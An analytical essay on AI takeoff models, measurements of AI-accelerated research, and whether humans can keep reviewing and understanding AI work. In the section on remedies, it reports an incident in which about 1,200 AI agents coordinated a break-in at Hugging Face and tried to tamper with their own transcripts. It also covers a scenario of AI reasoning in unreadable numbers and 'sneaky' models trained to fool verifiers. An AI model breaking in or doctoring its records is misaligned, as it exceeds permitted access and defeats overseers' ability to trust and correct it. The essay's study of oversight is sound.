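Kurzweil's equations are closer to the current ones than his reputation suggests. In the notation used here, his basic model sets λ and β to 1, so r is also 1. He assumed the growth in spending that produced his extra acceleration. The 2026 models include economic loops meant to explain that growth, in which better AI earns the money that pays for the next round of chips.

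Solomonoff's 1985 equations effectively set λ to 1 and β to 0, so his loop was certain to accelerate. Current models keep the loop but allow β to be large enough to stop the acceleration, so Good's conclusion depends on numbers he had no way to measure.

Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve forever on a fixed supply of chips. But the models' equations don't determine at what level of capability this happens. The same value of r today is compatible with a takeoff that stops when AI systems are slightly better than the best human researchers, or one that continues until the gap is as large as Good imagined. The models also have no variable for what people understand, so even a model with the right value of r couldn't be used to predict whether people could still communicate with the resulting AI.

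## What measurements say about the strength of the loop

Takeoff models take r, the returns to research, as an input, so researchers have had to estimate it separately, using the history of AI development. They have also tried to measure how much today's AI systems speed up the research behind their successors. The results bear only on the claim that AI progress will accelerate. Some estimates of r suggest that progress would accelerate once AI research is fully automated, and most signs suggest that this acceleration hasn't begun. The data are poor enough that either conclusion could be wrong.

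### Counting papers

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language modelling as a stand-in for research effort, and compared it with estimates of how fast algorithms in each field had improved. Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models.

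The uncertainty is large. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, at which the loop would soon fade. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of improvement for each field, not yearly measurements, so they had to assume steady progress.

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to predict a tenfold speed-up within about 1.5 years of full automation, if r stays the same and nothing else slows progress. The timing is less certain than r. Their λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers normally duplicate some of one another's work. Ho and Whitfill admit that such values are unrealistic but hope that the ratio λ/β is still about right. Even if it is, the timing also depends on the sizes of λ and β. With the same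 r and a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

Paper counts also miss ideas that come from other fields. For example, many language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network and owe much to work in computer vision. Chan and colleagues add that developers used far more computing power every year while algorithms improved. Some algorithms, including the transformer behind language models, help much more in large models than in small ones. If the supply of chips had stayed fixed, those algorithms would have achieved less, so the historical r is probably too high for a loop that runs on software alone. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, and this omission could make r too low.

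Ho and Whitfill tried a second method with figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's computing budget grew about 3.7-fold, its staff about 2.3-fold, and algorithmic efficiency roughly threefold. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research spending, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, and r is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

They then point out that both methods share a problem, which is that automation would multiply research labour but not the chips used for experiments. If those chips account for two-thirds of research effort, doubling the labour increases the total by only 26%, and the r relevant to the loop is a third of the original figure. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63, and the figure for OpenAI falls to about 0.3. On this calculation, software alone could not keep progress accelerating.

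### More researchers or more chips

The calculation assumes that researchers can partly make up for having too few experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of chips to staff when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, automated researchers could keep finding better algorithms with the chips they had, by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, a shortage of chips eventually limits progress however many researchers there are. Ho and Whitfill's adjustment uses a value of 1.

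Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff to chips between 2014 and 2024, as computation became much cheaper relative to salaries. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

The first version of the estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at 2.58, which means researchers can easily replace chips. The second version counts experiments near the size of the latest models instead of raw computing power. Those experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than computation got cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers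 achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu can't say which version is right, because that depends on whether experiments have to get bigger as models do. Developers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, as Chan and colleagues note, but results from small experiments may be misleading.

The data can't settle the matter either. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies adjusted that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing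 in 2024. The results would stand if the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

A shortage of chips could also take a long time to matter. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and chips start with equal weight, the exact limit is 2⁵, or 32. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same formula gives a limit of only 2. Forethought quotes Epoch AI's remark that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

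### Fifteen per cent a point

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop is now. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is above 1:

- r, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year.
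- The proportional rise in research productivity from one more point on the index, which they don't know.
- The number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they put at 6.5, from the relationship between models' scores and the computing power used in training.

For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive (1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15). If researchers triple algorithmic efficiency, the index rises by about 7 points. At 15% a point, that roughly triples research effort, which is enough to triple efficiency again if r is 1. If each point added less, each round of the loop would produce a smaller gain than the last.

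They estimated the actual gain per point by comparing two dates. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, an AI agent for programming. Studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at that time, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity in a survey for the system card (a developer's technical report on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, another 2026 model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. An average of 15% would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

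Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2% to 4% a point. Salaries are also only part of the cost of research. If they make up a third of it, quadrupling staff output raises total research effort by about 59%, or 3% a point.

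The threshold is uncertain too, because r depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table varies only this rate, using four of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. The lowest estimate covers only the main stage of training at the largest scale, and the highest covers the whole process of building a model.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
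|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9% a point would already be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in the first half of 2026. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower than in the table.

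The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the first. If productivity rose by only 20% over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight, the recent gain would be roughly 15% a point, about level with the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

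Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might accelerate only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to improve rapidly at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as optimising code or proving theorems, than at messier work. The capability gap would then grow quickly in mathematics but slowly in work such as running a hospital.

### What the companies report

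Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) acknowledges that benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. Outsiders therefore rely on what the companies publish. By May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code. Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake*, a summary of the paper, adds that a typical engineer now merges about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain.

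AI can write a large share of the code without speeding up research much. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A reader commenting on the same blog makes a broader objection, that companies with AI also choose different work. If engineers ask Claude for a thousand tests that nobody would have paid a person to write, Claude's share of the code rises while research hardly changes.

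Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures research more directly, by estimating how much of the company's research and development AI completes with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of tasks automated is a weak measure of how much faster the whole company progresses. If AI instantly did a random 26% of the work and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go only about 35% faster.

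People also disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated roughly fortyfold, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about fivefold. If progress depends on the speed of labour in the way the models assume, a true fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 30% on Anthropic's estimate and 80% on Redwood's guess.

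OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. More than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. OpenAI also reported 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

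Companies that need investors have an obvious reason to exaggerate. But *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own post at the same time, calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to set mandatory safety rules. His post makes it less likely that he thought the figures were inflated, though they could still be wrong because of poor measurement.

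Some evidence also concerns judgement, which matters more than typing speed. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, and Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

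### A steady slope

If the loop were already accelerating progress, capability should be rising faster than before. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose by 17 points, or about 16 a year. The pace therefore changed little while Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it.

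Ordinary causes can account for this slope. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Applying their figure of 6.5 to that growth, and to algorithms that become three times as efficient every year, gives a predicted rise of 16 to 18 points a year. That leaves no unexplained gain to credit to AI doing research. But the slope alone can't rule out that AI is already making up for ideas getting harder to find, and that progress would have slowed without it.

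Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* the same month, read OpenAI's chart of performance on the company's real research tasks as flat.

METR's time horizon does show faster progress. It measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Chan and colleagues say it doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. But the speed-up began when AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so AI's contribution to research is unlikely to explain most of it.

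Agents also did poorly in a test of complete research projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers, and so were best placed to judge, rejected the results in both cases. Two cases are very few, and newer models have appeared since, but agents do little to strengthen the loop if their engineering leads to the wrong research.

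### Twenty-five researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with AI researchers in August and September 2025. The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

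Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Eleven people mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and many of them expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard.

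The sharpest division was between researchers at the leading companies, who mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, and academics, who more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail, but acknowledged that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Sceptics added that the companies have a financial interest in exaggeration. Academics said their culture rewards criticism, and that someone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crank. These influences could bias either group's views, whatever the true value of r.

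Field and colleagues don't claim their sample is representative. They recruited ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and people who consider the subject important were presumably more likely to take part. One researcher identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted the participants' positions into categories.

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration in effective computing power by 2029 at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 8%. (Effective computing power combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms.) The interviews and these forecasts predate the coding agents of 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds.

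### Measurements that would settle the question

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that almost all of it depends on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The evidence could get worse if companies keep their best AI research systems for internal use, as half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected them to.

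Much of the missing data is ordinary accounting. To estimate r, outsiders need to know how each company divides its research spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, and how fast each part is growing. They also need to know how much computing power went into training each model since 2024. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the progress came from better algorithms and how much from larger budgets. Companies could publish both sets of numbers without giving away any algorithms.

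Resolving the dispute about chips requires experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers computing budgets of randomly chosen sizes and comparing how many useful improvements they find. If teams with a tenth of the chips found nearly as many, a shortage of chips would do little to slow the loop. Someone would still have to test the improvements on the largest models, which only a few companies can afford to do. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

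Ho and Whitfill also ask how much progress has come from better training data rather than better algorithms. AI systems can produce and check their own data in mathematics and programming, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results. If most past progress came from data, the loop could be strong in mathematics and programming but weak in biology.

The most direct test of the 15% threshold would be a randomised trial inside a company. A company whose new model leads the old one by one point on Epoch AI's index, as Claude Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.7, could give the new model to half of its research teams and leave the others with the old one for a few months. If the first group produced at least 15% more useful research from the same budget, the loop would meet the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculate. The company would need many teams to detect so small a difference,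 and a way to measure useful research other than counting lines of code.

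## Whether faster progress would itself put AI beyond human understanding

Suppose the companies publish the missing figures and r turns out to be well above 1, so that AI progress accelerates once AI systems do all the research. People might still understand everything those systems produced, because most takeoff models describe growth only in the amount of work AI can do on a given number of chips.

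### A labour explosion

In those models, greater efficiency adds more automated researchers, each exactly as good as before. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He regards it as a lower bound on what might happen, because AI systems could also make their successors more intelligent. But he points out that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) had already treated explosions of speed and of intelligence separately.

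Chan and colleagues think one company could run millions of automated researchers. Together, they would be what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence. Nobody could read all their work, but if each was only as good as a top human researcher, no part of it would have to be harder to follow than a human's work.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI objects to treating the number of researchers as a substitute for their quality. He points out that if only the total amount of labour matters, some number of first-year computer science students must be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so his model has two variables. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on the tasks it can do with a given amount of computing power.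 *Capability* is the share of research tasks it can do.

Progress keeps accelerating in this model only if both improve fast enough. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up the rest. With L human researchers and a share α of tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output above the equivalent of

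L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)) researchers,

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating half the tasks allows at most a sixfold increase in output, and automating 90% allows about 370-fold.

Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both were above 1 in 49% of draws, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion because the data are too poor. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws, so whether progress accelerates probably depends more on how fast AI gets cheaper to run than on how fast it learns new tasks.

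Even Tadepalli's capability variable can't show AI moving beyond human understanding, because it counts only tasks that people can do. If a system does one of those tasks better than any person, the model treats this as a gain in efficiency, as if the system had done ordinary work with fewer resources. He acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, meaning better judgement than any person has about which ideas to pursue. One would expect such an explosion to produce work that people can't follow, but the model can't be used to predict it.

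### How a measure can reach infinity

A graph of AI capability may head towards infinity because of how capability is measured, rather than because intelligence is becoming unlimited. Ord's example is the average time between failures. A system that succeeds at 99% of one-hour tasks works for an average of 100 hours between failures. At 99.9% it works for 1,000 hours, and at 100% the time is infinite, though the last step improved the success rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Switching to a scale that ends at 100% can remove the infinity, but taking logarithms, as chess ratings do, can't.

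Physicists met the same problem with Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole. It contained an infinity at the event horizon, and they took decades to establish that the infinity came from his choice of coordinates.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system has an even chance of finishing, is similar. Suppose that a system has a constant 1% chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. Its horizon is then about 69 hours. If the chance is 0.1%, the horizon is about 690 hours, and a system that never failed would have an infinite one. Ord points out that such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Other systems might also solve much harder problems of the same kind with less computing power.

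The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, so a task that nobody can do has no length on this scale. The time horizon could therefore rise without limit even if a person could have produced every result.

### Thirty thousand pages an hour

AI could still produce too much work for people to read and understand. Anthropic reports running 30,000 agents at once. If each wrote one page an hour, day and night, together they would write 720,000 pages a day. A person who reads 30 pages an hour for eight hours gets through 240, so the company would need 3,000 full-time readers to keep up.

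Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI did all the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The company would then need 300,000 readers, even though every page might be clear to anyone who spent two minutes on it.

People already work in organisations where nobody reads everything. But when people write the pages, at least one person has usually understood each one. If AI agents write the pages and other agents review them, perhaps no person will have understood any of them.

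*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of code changes they merged within a year. Developers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main code. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

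| Share of pull requests | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| AI reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

On these figures, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

The code didn't get visibly worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain, and that the company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on coding tools. The study is good evidence that people stop reading closely when there is too much to read, but it isn't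 evidence that the code was too difficult for them.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI-produced work will overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They examined open-source projects at 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on code in early 2024. The rate for other changes had also fallen, to 46% of the early 2024 level, although some of those changes probably contained undetected AI-written code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also describes tired reviewers who skim or skip changes, and quotes one company's instructions to its agents, which forbid any human code review.

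### Losing the ability to follow

People who stop reading code may also get worse at reading it. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research, they could lose both the opportunities and the expertise they need to find and fix problems. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI weakened their understanding and ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. An engineer who lacks the time to read changes and approves them unread for five years may then be unable to follow code they could have followed in 2024.

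Some staff at AI companies already report losing track of their work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and an OpenAI researcher who said he barely looked at raw code any more.

AI 2027, the scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast accompanies, takes this much further. At a fictional company, AI systems make a week's progress every night, and most of the human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. The systems have also stopped reasoning in words and instead pass themselves long lists of numbers, which hold far more information than text but which people can't read. To find out what a system is thinking, the staff must ask it for a translation or try to decode the numbers.

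This doesn't require speed or great intelligence, since even a mediocre system could reason in numbers. But a company in a race has a reason to adopt such a method if it makes its systems more capable. The scenario shows how a design decision could leave people unable to understand AI, though it is a forecast and not evidence that any company will make that decision.

### A century in a decade

Governments would also have to understand the consequences of the research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. This would force people to make a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions, for instance about new weapons or the rights of digital beings. Their estimates are again of labour. Even if AI improved at half its recent rate, its contribution to technology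 could overtake that of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold, measured in human-researcher equivalents, within a decade.

A century of progress in a decade would be ten times the usual pace. Diplomats took 23 years after the first atomic bombs to agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and if events moved ten times faster, they would have a little over two years. They could understand any one invention, but they would have to deal with many at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that people could always leave such decisions to AI, partly because some decisions would arise early or have to be made before an opportunity closed.

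Chan and colleagues note that even AI systems far better than people might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. If so, the large amount of new material would be mostly software and theory, and governments would have longer to learn about new machines and drugs.

### Reading less, or producing less

Sampling is the remedy that takes the least work. If a fraction f of the work has a certain fault, the chance that n randomly chosen pieces all lack it is (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula for what they call comprehension audits, in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company must hold back any system that depends on that research. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure,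 however much work the company produces.

If only one piece in a thousand were faulty, reaching the same confidence would take about 4,600 audits. Sampling is therefore much better at finding widespread neglect than a single act of sabotage. No leading AI company has tested the proposal.

If an AI system summarized all of the 30,000 agents' work, reducing every thousand pages to one, it would produce 30 pages an hour, which one person could read. But the summary might omit the one line that mattered, and the reader couldn't tell without going back to the original. A manager who relies on a colleague's summary has the same problem, but can usually question someone who understands the details.

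AI assistants can look for what a summary would miss. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, developers describe using AI to explain changes and to decide which ones deserve their attention. This helps only to the extent that the assistant's mistakes differ from those of the code's author. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 10% still do.

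All these remedies also depend on accurate records. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly working in isolation, coordinated a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The researchers consider using AI reliably for oversight an unsolved problem.

Slower development addresses the cause, but it could greatly reduce output. If the company in the example had 100 full-time readers and required a person to read every page, it could run only 1,000 of its 30,000 agents. Preventing self-sustaining acceleration might require a smaller restriction. At Tadepalli's central estimate, lowering the returns to efficiency by about 6% would be enough, though a limit that small would hardly reduce the volume of work already being produced. A company that slowed down alone could also fall behind its rivals, and the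 extra time would help only if people spent it on understanding the work.

### Too much or too hard

Giving people more time would help show whether the volume of research or its difficulty was limiting their understanding. A company could choose pieces of AI research at random and ask experts to explain them after an hour, a day and a month. If the experts understood nearly everything after a month, the problem was volume, and more readers or slower development would solve it. If their understanding stopped improving long before they understood nearly everything, and other experts got stuck at the same points, the work was probably too difficult. The experts should include people who still do research by hand, because otherwise the test might only detect lost skills.

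Comprehension audits could supply some of this evidence. Bodkin and colleagues want them to happen at short notice to keep people from studying beforehand, so a first failure wouldn't show whether the staff had failed to understand the work or had never looked at it. The follow-up would be more informative, because staff who passed after a few weeks of study had been short of time, while repeated failure despite good teaching would suggest that the work was too hard for them.

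The data from He and colleagues suggest that the volume of work delayed reviewers more than difficulty understanding it. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size, but they needed no more rounds of revision. However, code for business software is very different from the discoveries a superintelligence might make.

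## Whether people can follow what stronger machines find

Evidence about how hard it is for people to follow what stronger machines find has to come from fields where machines already do things that the best people can't. Board games are the clearest case, and AI systems have recently begun to prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. None of these systems is a superintelligence. The evidence is relevant only to the claim that people won't be able to communicate with far more capable machines, and it affects some versions of that claim more than others.

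### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find out whether the program had developed ideas about chess that people lacked but could learn. (The journal *PNAS* published the work in 2025.)

Researchers searched the activity of AlphaZero's neural network for simple patterns that could account for a series of moves. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and if another AI program could learn it from examples. They then turned each of these patterns, which they call concepts, into chess puzzles.

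Four of the world's strongest players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculated continuations in the same positions, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages and the number of puzzles at each stage.

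| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 after it, though the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. No comparison group took the second test without the lesson, so practice or easier puzzles may explain some of the gain.

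The players' comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores. In one position, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop immediately to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn advance, then withdrew it to that square. The pawn advance weakened the opponent's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work later. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called the move clever and correctly explained what it provoked. On puzzles based on this concept, the same player found none of AlphaZero's four plans before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

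One grandmaster didn't learn another concept, which involved valuing space on the board above captured pieces. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected the right move in a later puzzle, thinking the opponent had a good reply with the rook. AlphaZero's analysis included the same reply but rated the rook as badly placed.

The study counts against the claim that nobody can teach people a stronger machine's conclusions. It does little to undermine the weaker claim about prediction, because the grandmasters still failed to predict more than half of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson. It also can't show how much of AlphaZero's chess people could learn, because Schut and colleagues had already discarded the concepts they couldn't teach to another AI.

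### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. Other superhuman programs followed over the next year or so. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how professional play changed.

The study used 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move it would have chosen itself. If KataGo's choice gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, which is 3 points lower, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

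The quality of human moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game, and their new moves got better. Before the superhuman programs, a move that took a game into a new sequence was about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, it was about 0.1 points worse.

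Memorising the programs' moves could explain some of this improvement, but not all of it. About 60% of players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of openings had never been played before in the historical record, so players couldn't have memorised the right reply to each position. Players also got better at replying when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

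Shin and colleagues leave open exactly how the programs caused the improvement. Their evidence is a change over time, with no comparison group of professionals who lacked access to the programs. Players could also have improved without understanding why the new moves were better. A player may learn from hundreds of examples that an early invasion of the corner works well and still be unable to say why. The study is therefore less direct evidence than the chess experiment that people can learn a machine's reasons, but it covers a whole profession over several years.

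### Why games are an easy case

A chess program can refute a bad idea in seconds by playing out the reply. Everyone accepts the rules, the result settles most disagreements, and a player can replay a position as often as needed. A finance minister who doubts a machine's advice can't replay the economy with a different tax rate. The four grandmasters had also spent most of their lives studying chess, and few ministers have studied tax for as long.

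Even in chess, part of a program's advantage may be impossible to teach. Schut and colleagues distinguish knowledge that people lack from calculation, and looked only for the former. AlphaZero can defend a complicated position by examining far more continuations than a person could, and a grandmaster can't learn to do that. In a field where most of a machine's lead came from calculation, people might learn very little from it, even if they could easily follow every step.

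### Correct answers that people couldn't check

Outside games, an AI system usually has to put its reasoning into words. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that training can make a language model's written reasoning much harder to follow. They rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for getting the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because the model solved each question in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible.

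Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. They did this reliably before the model's training, but became slower and less accurate as it went on. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking mattered most. The solutions became harder to check because the training didn't reward clear writing, not because the mathematics became too hard for the contractors.

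Kirchner and colleagues trained a second, much smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the large model in two roles, a helpful one that was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and a sneaky one that was rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They repeated the training in rounds so that the verifier kept learning from the latest attempts to fool it.

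Over these rounds, the helpful solutions became correct more often, and people judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the original model's solutions and much more often correct. But the model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a shortfall the paper calls a "legibility tax". A company might be able to avoid this by letting one model reason in any way, then training another to turn the result into a readable proof.

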